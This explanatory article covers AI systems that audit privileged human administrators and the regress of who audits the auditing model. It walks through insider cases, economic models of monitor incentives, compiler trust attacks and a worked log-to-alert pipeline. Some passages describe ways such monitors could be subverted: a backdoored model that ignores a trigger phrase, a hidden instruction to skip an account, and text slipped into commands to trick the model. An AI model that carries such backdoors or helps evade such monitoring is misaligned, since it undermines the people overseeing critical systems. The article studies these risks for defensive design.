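# AI systems that audit human administrators, and who controls the auditing model

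## Why administrators are hard to audit, and the proposal to use AI

An administrator is someone whose job lets them change systems, permissions or logs that other staff cannot change. Administrators create and delete accounts, decide who may open which files, restore backups and repair databases. Security auditing means checking stored records to see whether people have used such powers properly. Administrators are the hardest staff to audit because they can often access those records, and because almost nobody has time to read them. Since about 2024, some AI safety researchers and at least one AI company have proposed using AI to read them.

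The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *privileged user* as someone "authorized (and therefore, trusted)" to perform security functions that ordinary users may not. This trust comes with the job, whether or not the person deserves it. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, using access that the organisation gave them. It also describes "privilege creep", in which people change roles and nobody cancels their old access, so after some years a fairly junior employee may hold more power than anyone intended. As a result, more people probably have administrator-like powers than have "administrator" in their job title.

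Insiders can do other harm besides theft. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) includes the case of Terry Childs, the principal network engineer of San Francisco's telecommunications department. Childs had legitimate control of the city's fibre-optic network and denied the city administrative control over parts of it. US government definitions of insider risk do not require bad intent, since a careless administrator can do as much damage as a hostile one.

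### The log and the person who looks after it

An access log records who opened, changed or ran what, and when. A typical entry might show that an account opened the payroll database at 02:14 from a particular laptop. Some organisations also record whole sessions, including keystrokes, websites visited and files transferred. NIST, in its catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, advises organisations to consult lawyers before recording sessions.

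Somebody has to manage a system's logs, because disks fill up and some programs produce so many entries that they obscure everything else. The NIST catalogue therefore lets an organisation name people who may change what a system logs, and it gives saving system resources as one ordinary reason for logging less. But an administrator with that permission can also reduce logging just before copying a database. The catalogue acknowledges that people who hold privileged access and are also the subject of an audit may undermine it "by inhibiting audit activities or modifying audit records".

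A recent US prosecution suggests how quickly the temptation to clear logs can arise. The Department of Justice alleges that Muneeb Akhter, one of two brothers under indictment, deleted about 96 databases of US government information. According to court documents, he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs about a minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database. These are allegations, and asking how to clear the logs does not show that he cleared them.

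An organisation can protect its logs in several standard ways. It can send them to a physically separate machine, preferably one with a different operating system, so that breaking into the first machine does not give access to the second. It can write them to discs that accept data only once. NIST does not count a tape cartridge or USB drive with a write-protect switch, since someone can flip the switch. The organisation can also give most administrators read-only access to the logs, let only a smaller group manage them, and require two people to approve any deletion.

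These measures help a good deal against a single administrator with something to hide. But a smaller group of people still runs the separate machine or approves the deletions, which raises the question of who audits that group, and who audits its auditors. NIST suggests rotating the approvers in case two of them collude. A more basic problem is that somebody has to read the logs to catch anyone, however well the logs are preserved.

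### Robert Hanssen's searches

Robert Hanssen's case is useful because the record-keeping worked but the review of those records failed. Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spied for Soviet and later Russian intelligence, with long breaks, from November 1979 until the bureau arrested him in February 2001. At least three of the human sources he betrayed were executed. The main public account is the unclassified summary of *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), for which the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, reviewed more than 368,000 pages and interviewed Hanssen at length.

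From 1995 Hanssen was the FBI's liaison at a State Department office. The job took a few hours a day, and nobody supervised him. The FBI gave him a desktop computer connected to Automated Case Support, the system that held its case files. He searched it for his own name and home address, and for the places where he and his handlers left packages and signals for each other. If the bureau had begun to suspect him, one of those searches might well have brought up the case file.

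In the spring of 1999, Hanssen discovered that the FBI was hunting for a Russian mole, its most significant Russian espionage investigation at the time. Staff had mistakenly loaded many of the documents into the case system. Hanssen was the mole, but the investigators had focused on a CIA officer. Within a day Hanssen had that officer's real name, and he decided to warn the Russians about the investigation.

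All of this left traces. The case system had an audit function, as Justice Department regulations required, but the FBI reviewed the audit trail only after an allegation, and nobody had made one about Hanssen. He ran thousands of searches for sensitive material unrelated to his work. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that an audit would have shown that he was worth investigating, and that he would have struggled to invent an innocent explanation. That conclusion benefits from hindsight, and the drop sites would have meant little to a reviewer who did not already know what they were. But a reviewer would have needed no special knowledge to find it odd that he searched for his own name and address.

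Hanssen was an ordinary user of this system with far too much access, and the inspector general's summary describes no tampering with its log. An administrator in his position could also have edited the log, though Hanssen did not need to. He did have the skills to cause that sort of trouble. In the early 1990s he broke into colleagues' hard drives, grew nervous, and reported the break-in to management as a demonstration of poor security. Years later, FBI computer specialists found that he had tried to install password-breaking software, and he told the security manager that he had been trying to connect a colour printer. He faced no consequences for either episode.

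He also told his debriefers that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very high. A convicted spy has reasons to blame the system, but if he was telling the truth, routine log reviews might have deterred him as well as caught him.

One of the 21 recommendations that followed was for two kinds of audit. The first would flag unauthorised access to sensitive cases in real time. The second would look for employees using FBI computers to find out whether they were under investigation. At the time, the bureau still relied on case agents to check, after the fact, who had accessed their case files.

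The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) found considerable progress on the security of the case system, though the FBI had classified the details of its new monitoring. It also described the case of Leandro Aragoncillo, an FBI intelligence analyst in New Jersey. In November 2004 a colleague who knew that his group worked on terrorism walked past his desk and saw case-system search results with the words "Philippines" and "corruption" highlighted. She reported it the same day to the security officer, who doubted there was any concern because Aragoncillo's screen faced the room and the officer thought nobody would do such a thing in public. The authorities arrested Aragoncillo in September 2005. According to the criminal complaint, he had downloaded and printed 101 sensitive documents, 37 of them classified Secret,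 and passed them to current and former Philippine officials. He pleaded guilty and received ten years in prison.

In that case, someone noticed the problem by luck and reported it to the right person, without result. Software that reads every search would remove the need for luck, but it would do nothing about the security officer.

### How many people it would take

The FBI failed to read its logs partly out of neglect. But human staff could not read everything even if they tried, and a rough calculation shows how far short they would fall.

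Siemens, the German engineering group, collects about 6 billion logged events a day across more than 300,000 devices, according to Elastic, the vendor whose software it uses for the job. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each event and worked eight hours without a pause would get through 5,760 a day. Reviewing every event would therefore take about 1.04 million people, more than the roughly 600,000 users the system covers.

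This overstates the problem in one way, because machines generate a large share of such events in routine work, and nobody would propose reading those by eye. But suppose, purely for illustration, that one event in a thousand records something an administrator did. There are then 6 million entries to read, and the company needs about 1,040 full-time reviewers, which is still absurd. Five seconds per entry is also too short, because a single entry seldom shows anything wrong by itself. To judge it, a reviewer has to look at what the same person did before and after, and at what their job was that week.

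By comparison, reading one person's log takes little time. If Hanssen's "thousands" of searches came to five thousand, one reviewer working at the same pace could have read them all in a day, but the FBI lacked a reason to choose him. An organisation that can read only a few people's logs has to decide beforehand whom to suspect, and a competent insider takes care to avoid suspicion.

Companies already use software to handle the volume. The Siemens system groups its 6 billion daily events into roughly 170 cases. Staff write detection rules for known patterns, and new rules, which once waited three or four weeks in a backlog, now take less than a week to deliver. But these rules find only patterns that their authors thought of. A rule could have caught an FBI agent searching for his own address only if someone had anticipated that behavior. The inspector general recommended that check only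 after the arrest.

### Handing the reading to AI

Since 2024, AI safety researchers have discussed using AI to address this shortage of labour. If a capable AI model costs little to run, an organisation can use it to read every log entry and command, and to interpret roughly what each command does. In what follows, the auditing model is the AI model that reads records of human actions and flags those that look suspicious. The auditing system is that model plus its log feeds, its settings and the means of delivering its alerts.

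In the first form of the proposal, the auditing model sits between the administrator and the machine. Before each command runs, the model receives it along with the surrounding context and rates how suspicious it is. If the rating is high, the system blocks the command and alerts another person at the company, who is supposed to investigate. If the command is only somewhat suspicious, the system runs it as normal and marks it for later review without telling the administrator. Many firms already require a second employee to approve certain dangerous operations, but they limit this to a few because it takes up two people's time. A model could check every command.

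The second form removes the human administrator's dangerous access. An AI does the administrator's work, and the administrator asks for it in English, for example to add a user or restore a backup. This design responds to the risk that a skilled administrator might write a command with a harmful side effect too subtle for a monitoring model to notice. Such an effect should be harder to hide in a plain request, though this is not certain. The AI now holds the dangerous access, so a good deal depends on who can instruct or alter it.

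AI could also help in two more modest ways. It could write very detailed permissions, so that each employee can do their own job and little else. Tools for this already exist, such as SELinux (a set of security controls for the Linux operating system), but few people outside the military put up with the work of configuring them. AI could also investigate the alarms that existing software raises and that analysts never get to.

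Besides cost, a second argument for using AI is that human auditors would themselves be a security risk. If a company hired a thousand people to read administrators' commands, they would see many of its secrets, and each would be a potential insider who needed watching, however cheap their labour. An AI reader has no debts or grievances, a foreign intelligence service cannot befriend it, and the company can wipe its memory after each task. On this view, abundant AI makes some policies workable that fail with humans alone, either because there are too few staff or because there is nobody to watch the auditors. The argument is open to doubt because people still choose the model, write its instructions and receive its alerts, and these operators may well be administrators themselves.

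The original argument did not address the possibility that the AI itself might be the threat. It acknowledged that an insider might slip text into a command to trick the model into approving it, but held that insiders get few chances to practise because one failed attempt can end in dismissal. This point is somewhat weakened by the fact that insiders can rehearse at home on public models. The argument was fairly hopeful about stopping insiders from stealing large amounts of data, but very uncertain about whether the techniques would radically reduce computer security risk overall. Martin and Mercer, who come from personnel security, propose a smaller role for AI, suggesting that it could summarise event and access logs that may contain pointers to insider risk, and prompt human practitioners about what to do next.

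### What is planned and what is running

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has the most explicit corporate plan. The October 19, 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap includes the goal of "moving toward" an "eyes on everything" state for its internal AI development by January 1, 2027. Anthropic wants to have "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" and to use AI to analyse them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

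Monitoring humans and AI systems in the same way makes some sense at a company where both write code and run experiments. Pistillo and colleagues make a similar case to the US government, arguing that AI models now have authorised access to classified networks while most insider-risk programmes still define an insider as a person. They want the government, which already vets cleared staff continuously and monitors their activity on classified networks, to adapt those measures to AI models.

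Anthropic (2026) announced the goal in February, in a post on its revised safety policy. It described the roadmap's contents as public goals "rather than being hard commitments" and said it would openly grade itself against them. By October 19 the company had finished one goal early, moved the deadline of another from May to September, and retired a third in its current form. Its list of updates had no entry for "eyes on everything", which was due about ten weeks later. Another roadmap goal with the same deadline, fully automated investigation of attacks, concerns outsiders who misuse Anthropic's products. Among related projects, inference verification, a way of checking that outputs come from a particular model, had reached the prototype stage.

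Parts of this proposal are already in use. Companies routinely collect logs centrally, screen them with rules, and use tools that look for unusual behaviour by individual users. AI is now reportedly used to search staff records for particular purposes, as with OpenAI's tool for finding leakers. The model that reads and can veto every administrator's command, and the AI that replaces the administrator, are still designs. When researchers described them in 2024, the AI companies had no plans to build them, though the researchers thought a company with capable enough models could do so quickly.

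## The argument that every auditor needs an auditor

The question of who audits the auditors is much older than computers. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon thought it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Some five centuries later, the Roman satirist Juvenal raised the question about husbands who set guards over their wives, since the husbands had no reason to trust the guards either. The economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) compared the two views in his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* He observed that today's leaders and officials plainly need oversight, and asked how far oversight can work.

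The worry takes the form of a regress, in which each solution recreates the problem one level up. For administrators, it runs like this:

1. An organisation can rely on an administrator only if a reliable auditor checks what the administrator does.
2. No auditor is reliable by nature. Any of them might shirk, lie or take a bribe.
3. Only a check by another reliable auditor can make an auditor reliable.
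4. The checks never form a loop, so nobody audits a person who directly or indirectly audits them.
5. The number of auditors is finite.

If all five premises are true, the organisation cannot rely on its administrators. A finite chain without loops has to end with an auditor whom nobody checks. That auditor is unreliable, which makes the next one down unreliable, and so on to the administrator. So anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The argument treats reliability as all or nothing, which is too harsh, since an auditor who catches half of all thefts is still worth having. But the premises help identify what each proposed answer depends on.

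### Hurwicz's answers

Hurwicz thought the regress was possible but not inevitable. His evidence was what he called "casual empiricism", the observation that people follow and enforce many rules reasonably well. He defined enforcement as successful if, among all the things a person could do, the illegal options are less attractive than the legal ones. An administrator's illegal options include editing the log and tampering with whatever reads it, so a system that deters theft only as long as nobody tampers with the auditor would fail this test.

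Some rules need no guardian, which contradicts premise 1. Hurwicz's example is a device in a car park that slashes the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit. Someone still has to install the device, and Hurwicz considered such rules perhaps the least important answer. He put more weight on people he called "intervenors", who have the power to discourage misconduct below them and whose ethics rule out corruption. They are counterexamples to premise 2, that no auditor is reliable by nature. Hurwicz believed such people exist but may be rare.

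He also argued that self-interest can do what premise 3 says only another auditor can do. In one case he describes, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting and prosecuted the corrupt members. Doing so helped the officials' careers and protected them from blame, so they had reasons to act even if nobody was auditing them. Voters can play a similar role by removing supervisors who tolerate corruption.

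Finally, Hurwicz imagined three guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. This contradicts premise 4, that the checks never form a loop. It is probably his weakest answer, because he assumes that watching someone makes them truthful, which is much of what is in dispute.

### Rahman's secret instructions

Rahman, another economist at the University of Minnesota, where Hurwicz taught, gave a more precise answer in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), which proposed a contract that gives a monitor a reason both to look and to tell the truth. The working version (Rahman, 2010) introduces the problem with Ann, who owns a restaurant, and Bob, whom she hires to check the till against the bills each night. If Ann pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, Bob can report one without counting. If she pays a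 bonus for finding no mismatch, he can report that without counting too. If she pays a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

Rahman's solution is for Ann to take money from the till now and then without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob now has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

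The same idea works when the monitor watches a person. Rahman calls the monitor Robinson and the worker Friday. Suppose monitoring Friday takes Robinson $100 worth of effort a day. The owner secretly tells Friday to work on 80% of days and to shirk on the other 20%, which she picks at random. She pays Robinson $125 for correctly reporting work, $500 for correctly reporting shirking, and nothing if his report differs from her instruction. Friday earns his wage only on days when she told him to work and Robinson confirms he did.

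| What Robinson does | Average pay per day | Cost of effort | What he keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and tells the truth | 0.8 × $125 + 0.2 × $500 = $200 | $100 | $100 |
| Never checks, always reports work | 0.8 × $125 = $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Never checks, always reports shirking | 0.2 × $500 = $100 | $0 | $100 |

These are the lowest payments that work, and they leave Robinson indifferent between checking and guessing. If the owner raises both payments by a tenth, Robinson keeps $120 by checking and $110 by guessing.

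The owner needs Friday to shirk on some days. If he always worked, Robinson could report work every day without looking, and Friday would soon realise that he could shirk. She can make the shirking rarer, but then she has to pay Robinson more for catching it. If Friday shirks on 1% of days, the reward has to be at least $10,000. The misconduct can also be harmless. Rahman suggests asking the worker to change the colour of his socks, and airports already test their X-ray staff by adding images of bombs to the screen.

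Rahman also has to deal with a monitor who departs from his instructions more subtly. If the departure changes the pattern of reports, the owner can design payments that punish it. If it never changes the pattern, whatever anyone else does, it catches misconduct as well as proper monitoring would, so the owner need not care. The monitor might then depart from that behavior too, but he has a finite number of options, so this process must end. The owner doesn't need a second monitor, so premise 3 is false in this model.

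The result depends on several assumptions:

- Robinson must not know what the owner told Friday.
- Checking must be able to reveal the misconduct. In one variant Friday can play solitaire, which looks exactly like work to Robinson and is at least as pleasant, and no contract can then ensure that he works.
- The owner must be able to make large enough payments and must keep her word. Rahman shows that the scheme breaks down if either Robinson or Friday is the owner.
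- Robinson and Friday must not collude. Friday could simply tell Robinson his instructions, and then neither would need to make any effort. Rahman offers a version in which Friday has nothing to gain by telling him, but it cannot stop Robinson from buying the information.

The owner in the model is also a problem if the aim is to audit everyone, because she may want cheap labour but never wants to steal from the till. The model doesn't cover cases where the person planting the misconduct is also a suspect.

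### A chain of monitors who can be bribed

The economist Bruno Strulovici thinks collusion is a serious problem for both Hurwicz's circle and Rahman's contract. In the circle, each guard has indirect control over his own guard. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (2021), Strulovici drops premise 5 and assumes an endless supply of monitors. The first can accuse a suspect, the second can investigate whether the first made up the accusation, and so on. Any monitor who finds wrongdoing can offer to hide it for money.

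To prevent this, the reward for exposing someone must be at least as large as the fine that person would pay. But a large reward also tempts the monitor to make accusations without investigating. Only a large fine from the next monitor can discourage that, and the next monitor then needs an even larger reward. Suppose an investigation costs a tenth of the largest reward that anyone can pay, and succeeds half the time. By Strulovici's formula, rewards have to grow by at least 5% per level, which takes them past the maximum within about 45 levels. Once one monitor has no reason to investigate honestly, the monitor below has nothing to fear and no reason to investigate honestly either, and so on down the chain. Strulovici therefore concludes that no one will guard the guardians if rewards and punishments are limited.

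He assumes that the monitors have no ethical motives and care only about money or something like it. One could read the result as support for Hurwicz's intervenors. It also suggests that even an unlimited number of cheap auditors would not end the regress if they can all be bribed.

### How an AI auditor differs from a human one

An AI model has no bank account or career, so nobody can bribe it in the ordinary sense. Strulovici's theorem therefore does not apply to the model itself, and premise 2 looks weaker for AI models than for humans.

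A model is also much easier to test than a human reviewer. An honest reviewer may later become easier to bribe, for example after running up gambling debts. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a file of numbers that stays the same until someone changes it, so an earlier test remains informative as long as nobody has changed the weights, settings or surrounding software.

The organisation can copy the model file and give it to an outsider to examine. It can also run the model twice on the same log entries, replacing the administrator's name the second time, to see whether the verdict changes. A human reviewer given the same test would remember the first case. The test needs care because many models give slightly different answers on each run unless the operators fix the source of randomness. Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, distinguishes scientific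 evidence, which others can reproduce, from the evidence left by a crime. The model's verdict is closer to scientific evidence, though the log it reads records something that happened once.

Testers can repeat such checks thousands of times. If they stage 3,000 thefts and the model flags them all, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in a thousand thefts of that kind. They learn much less about thefts unlike the ones they staged. If someone has trained the model to ignore any command containing a particular phrase, and no test includes the phrase, the model will pass.

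The case against AI auditors begins with this last possibility. The people who train and operate the model do have careers and bank accounts. On this view, the organisation still has to trust someone, and it now trusts them instead of the auditor.

The move could also make things worse, because one change to the model affects every verdict. In the earlier illustration, Siemens would need 1,040 reviewers. An insider who bribed one of them would control about 0.1% of the verdicts, and would not know which ones if the company assigned entries at random. But if the insider could add a line to an auditing model's instructions telling it to ignore a certain account, they would control every verdict on that account. Running a thousand copies of the model would not help, since they would all have the same instruction.

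Moving trust from the administrators to the people who control the auditor can still be worthwhile. If 500 people administer a company's systems and only five can change the auditor, the company can watch those five far more closely than it could watch all 500. This would reduce the problem, but somebody would still have to watch the five.

### Thompson's compiler

There is a well-known reason to doubt that an organisation can settle the matter by inspecting the auditor. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained the problem in his lecture for the Turing Award, a major prize in computing. It concerns compilers, the programs that translate the source code people write into the executable files computers run.

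Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described adding two pieces of hidden code to a compiler. The first recognised the Unix login program and altered it to accept a password that Thompson knew. If he had added only this piece, anyone reading the compiler's source code could have found it. The second recognised the compiler's own source code and put both pieces back whenever someone compiled it. Thompson could then delete both pieces from the source. Anyone who read the clean source and rebuilt the compiler from it would still get a corrupted compiler, because they had to build it with the corrupted one.

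Thompson concluded that no amount of checking the source code can make an untrusted program safe to use. He tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler 2010, first published in 2005) reports that Thompson also corrupted the disassembler, which people could have used to examine the executable file, so the checking tool came from the same source as the program they needed to check.

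AI models have a similar problem. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes hidden branches that appeared in model files only when software saved the model, so even a careful examination before that step would have found nothing. Asking an auditing model, or another model from the same developer, whether the auditing model is sound has much the same weakness as using Thompson's disassembler.

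### Wheeler's second compiler

David A. Wheeler, a computer security researcher, developed a reply to Thompson from an idea by Henry Spencer. He called it diverse double-compiling. Suppose a company suspects that compiler A contains something that is missing from its source code. In the simplest case, A's makers used A to compile its own source. The company finds an unrelated compiler, T, and does the following:

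1. It uses T to compile A's source code. This produces a new compiler, B. B's file will look different from A's because T writes machine code in its own way, but B should behave as A's source code prescribes.
2. It uses B to compile A's source code again, which produces C.
3. It compares C with A. If A is clean, A and B do the same job and should produce the same output from the same source, so C should match A bit for bit. If A contains hidden code that T does not reproduce, the files will differ.

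Wheeler tested this on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small compiler with a deliberate flaw like Thompson's. The method exposed the flawed one. It needs the source code, a second compiler that can handle it, and a compiler under test that always gives the same output for the same input. It shows only that the source and the executable correspond, so somebody still has to read the source to check for malicious behavior.

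T might be corrupt as well. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), accepts that a company that always built its software with T would have "merely moved" the attack to T. But if the company instead uses T only to check its usual compiler, an attacker has to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways. The defender can also choose T after the attack and keep the choice secret. So premise 3 is too strong, because the second checker does not have to be reliable in general, as long as it does not share the first checker's hidden flaw.

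In a mailing-list exchange titled *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, security researcher Gadi Evron (2009) was not persuaded that this ends the regress, since the defender still has to trust the second system. Wheeler agreed that people must eventually accept some components as trustworthy enough, but said this isn't blind faith if they have checked those components against something else. Wheeler seems right that the check adds evidence, though how much depends on how different the two systems are. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a real use of the method on the GNU Mes compiler. Three operating systems gave identical results, but all three used versions of GCC, so Wheeler thought the results added only limited confidence.

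The method is harder to apply to AI auditors. Two sound models from different developers will disagree about some log entries, so a mismatch between them proves little. The models may also make the same mistakes. In an experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that independently written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. This was largely not a problem for Wheeler because his test uses only one input, the compiler's source code, and two compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same elaborate hidden code by accident. But an auditing model has to judge millions of different entries, and a second model trained on similar data may well miss the same thefts.

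### What would stop the regress

None of these answers does without people. Hurwicz relies on voters and honest officials, Rahman on an owner who keeps her word, and Wheeler on a defender who picks the second compiler. For the regress to stop at an AI auditor, instead of continuing to its operators, the auditing system would probably have to meet conditions on both the software and the people around it:

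1. The model and settings that judge the real logs are the same ones that the testers examined, and the logs reaching the model are complete.
2. No administrator or operator can secretly change the model, its settings, its inputs or the delivery of its alerts. Someone outside the group that runs the system can see every change.
3. Some of the misconduct in the logs is staged. Neither the model nor its operators can tell it from the real thing, and the people who stage it are independent of both.
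4. At least one other check comes from a source that the same attacker is unlikely to have corrupted, and that is unlikely to share the model's blind spots.
5. Alerts about the operators themselves reach someone who has a reason to act on them, whether from principle or self-interest, and whom the operators cannot dismiss or pay off.

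## How an AI audit runs, from log entry to alert

Whether an auditing system could meet those conditions depends on its parts and on who runs them. The parts are easiest to see by following one action through a system that is working normally.

Suppose an engineer is on call for her company's mail service. At 01:50 an alarm wakes her because mail has stopped arriving. At 02:05 she requests emergency ("breakglass") access, giving the incident number and the reason "mail queue stuck, checking storage". A colleague approves. At 02:20 she copies a restricted file of customer billing records into her own directory. By 02:50 she has fixed the mail and closed the session. She may have copied the file to see whose mail was stuck, or to steal it.

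One of the fuller public accounts of how software might handle this is a simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026). Canale modelled a 200-person company on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure, generated the company's logs and ran several detection systems over them. Every system in the simulated company keeps a log, and the records match up neatly, so detection will usually be harder in real companies.

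### Recording the copy

The engineer's hour of work leaves entries in at least four logs. The emergency-access log records her reason and incident number, the session log records the commands she typed, the file store's log shows that her account opened the billing file, and the incident log shows the alarm. These entries are easy to miss because administrative logs make up only 0.4% of the simulated company's roughly 415,000 events a day.

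These entries are more or less informative depending on the tools the administrator used. *Design for Least Privilege*, a book chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues at Google, recommends tools that each do one narrow job, because the log can then record a precise action, such as installing a particular configuration file. In an open-ended session, the administrator can type almost anything, so an entry showing only that she opened the session is of little use. Google (2024) says it keeps complete transcripts of emergency sessions and feeds the commands to software that looks for malicious behaviour. Transcripts can still be hard to read, since some programs redraw the whole screen and a reviewer has to replay the session to follow it. The engineers who run the production systems usually set up this recording.

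Each machine then sends its entries to a central store, often called a SIEM (security information and event management system), which security engineers maintain. Some entries arrive late because laptops go offline for hours and collection software falls behind. A detector that acts too quickly might therefore evaluate the file copy before the entry for the incident that could explain it arrives.

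### Adding context

Software next combines the 02:20 entry with other company data: the engineer's job and team, the on-call schedule, the open incident, the approval, and which laptop is hers. Without the list of laptops, the software would treat her account and her device as two unrelated users and split the evidence between them.

Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, tested this joining at the University of Michigan Health System, where staff generated over 4 million access records in one week. For each record, their software looked for a chain of database entries leading from the patient back to the employee. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, that explains why he opened her file. If a nurse who works with Dr Dave opened it, the chain is one link longer. Such chains explained over 94% of the accesses. Reviewers could concentrate on the rest, though at 4 million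 accesses a week that could still be as many as 240,000.

For the engineer, the chain would run from the billing file to the service that owns it, then to an open incident on that service, and then to the person on call. It breaks because the open incident concerns mail, not the billing service. The break does not show that she did anything wrong, and an intact chain would show only that a legitimate reason was available.

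Joining records works better when staff give their reasons in a form that software can check. Barrett and colleagues describe how Google's engineers attach ticket or case numbers to logged actions. If a support worker opens a customer's payment details, software can confirm that the customer opened the case the worker cited. Security engineers normally write these checks, but the checks depend on records kept by others. Human resources keeps the staff list, IT the device list, and team managers the on-call schedule.

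### Statistical screening

Cheap software screens the joined records before a language model sees any of them. Some of it applies fixed rules, such as flagging emergency access when there is no open incident. The engineer passes that rule. The rest is statistical, and compares her with her own past or with her peers. A simple anomaly score is:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is what she did tonight, μ is the average for comparable nights, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much those nights vary. Suppose she usually reads 40 megabytes of restricted data on a night shift, with a standard deviation of 20, and tonight she read 100. Her score is 3. If her nights followed a bell curve, she would score that high about once in 740 shifts. But if her teammates average 90 megabytes with a standard deviation of 30, her score compared with them is 0.33, which is unremarkable. Comparing people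 with their own past tends to flag anyone whose duties have just changed, while comparing them with peers tends to flag anyone with an unusual job. The time of day matters too. Canale found that baselines that ignored it raised alarms about nightly backups.

One odd number is rarely enough, so the system combines several. In the version that Canale recommends, each signal has a strength s between 0 and 1, which the system discounts by f, the number of times a day that the rule behind it fires. The weight is w = s / (1 + f/10). The combined risk is 1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)(1 − w₃), and so on for further signals. With invented strengths and frequencies, the engineer's night might look like this:

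| Signal | Strength | Firings a day | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses production tools at night | 0.8 | 30 | 0.2 |
| Opens this billing file for the first time | 0.6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Reads far more restricted data than usual | 0.7 | 4 | 0.5 |

Her risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.8. The system opens a case when risk reaches 0.7, so it opens one for her. On a typical simulated day, about 422,500 events produced 4,732 signals and 85 cases for the language model. Security engineers write the rules and adjust the thresholds.

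Statistical detectors can miss people who have always misbehaved. Robert Hanssen searched FBI files improperly for years, so a baseline built from his own habits might have treated the searches as normal. Detectors can also miss someone who takes a little at a time. In Canale's design the risk halves every six hours, so the engineer's three signals would not have opened a case if they had come days apart. Detectors also do not distinguish actions by their purpose, so copying the billing file to repair the mail produces the same score as copying it to sell it.

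### Closer reading by a language model

A language model can read the commands and the stated reason and judge whether they match. Security staff already use models for part of this. A survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), cites a ten-month field study in which 45 analysts sent GPT-4 3,090 queries, of which 31% were about what a command did. The survey places this kind of help after alerts have been filtered, prioritised and correlated, because those steps still leave human analysts with too much to think about.

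In Canale's pipeline, the model receives the case, the engineer's role, team, usual hours and on-call status, and the last 25 events, with long entries cut to 400 characters. Its prompt includes a warning that legitimate work often looks suspicious. It must return a verdict of malicious, benign or needs review, along with a confidence level, the identifiers of the events it relied on, and a summary of at most two sentences. A "benign" verdict closes the case if the confidence is high enough, which in the recommended version means at least 0.9. That version also sends any case with a risk of 0.9 or more straight to a person, without using the model. The engineer's case has a risk of 0.8, so it goes to the model.

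*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tests systems that start from one alert and search the central store for more evidence, as an analyst would. Such a system could check whether mail engineers had used the billing file in earlier repairs. *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu in which several models vote on each log entry. A model's vote counts for more if it did well in earlier tests, and models that scored too low have no vote. In its October 2024 plans for detecting misuse by customers, Anthropic described a cheaper arrangement in which a small model scans everything and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one.

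Security engineers normally choose the models and write their instructions. In many companies, the same engineers may also maintain the log store and the screening rules, which would give one team control of most of the auditing system.

A language model that receives only 25 events cannot detect a pattern spread over six months unless an earlier stage has summarised it. The model may also lack information about local practices, such as mail engineers using billing records to identify affected customers. It can also classify misconduct as legitimate work because a false reason happens to fit the events. If the incident had concerned billing, the same theft would have looked like part of the repair.

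### The finding, the alert and the decision

The written finding on the engineer might read, "The on-call mail engineer copied a billing file that the incident record does not mention. No later command in the session used the copy." The event identifiers let an analyst check both statements without reading the whole transcript.

The auditing system then sends the finding as an alert. At Xiaohongshu, Li and colleagues divide the alerts between security operations engineers, who check the system's automatic decisions and handle routine problems, and security experts, who handle serious attacks. They estimate from past logs that this leaves staff with about 90% fewer log samples to analyse. At Google, according to Barrett and colleagues, teams usually review their own emergency access, because teammates know which actions are odd, while a central group looks for security breaches across the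 company.

In this example, a security analyst receives the alert and asks the engineer about the file. The engineer explains that she used it to find out whose mail was stuck, and her manager confirms that this is normal. The analyst asks her to delete the copy and closes the case. If her answer had been unsatisfactory, the analyst could have suspended her access and brought in investigators, human resources and lawyers.

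Many practitioners want this decision to stay with people. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 analysts, engineers, managers and attack testers between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. They worried that staff would rely too much on the models and miss real attacks. Some interviews predate much more capable models, but the participants blamed their own organisations' lack of readiness more than the models.

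### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

By the time the analyst asks about the file, the engineer has had a copy for some time. Later review can lead to her dismissal but cannot undo a theft. A system that checks each command before it runs could have stopped the copy, but it would also have slowed the repair.

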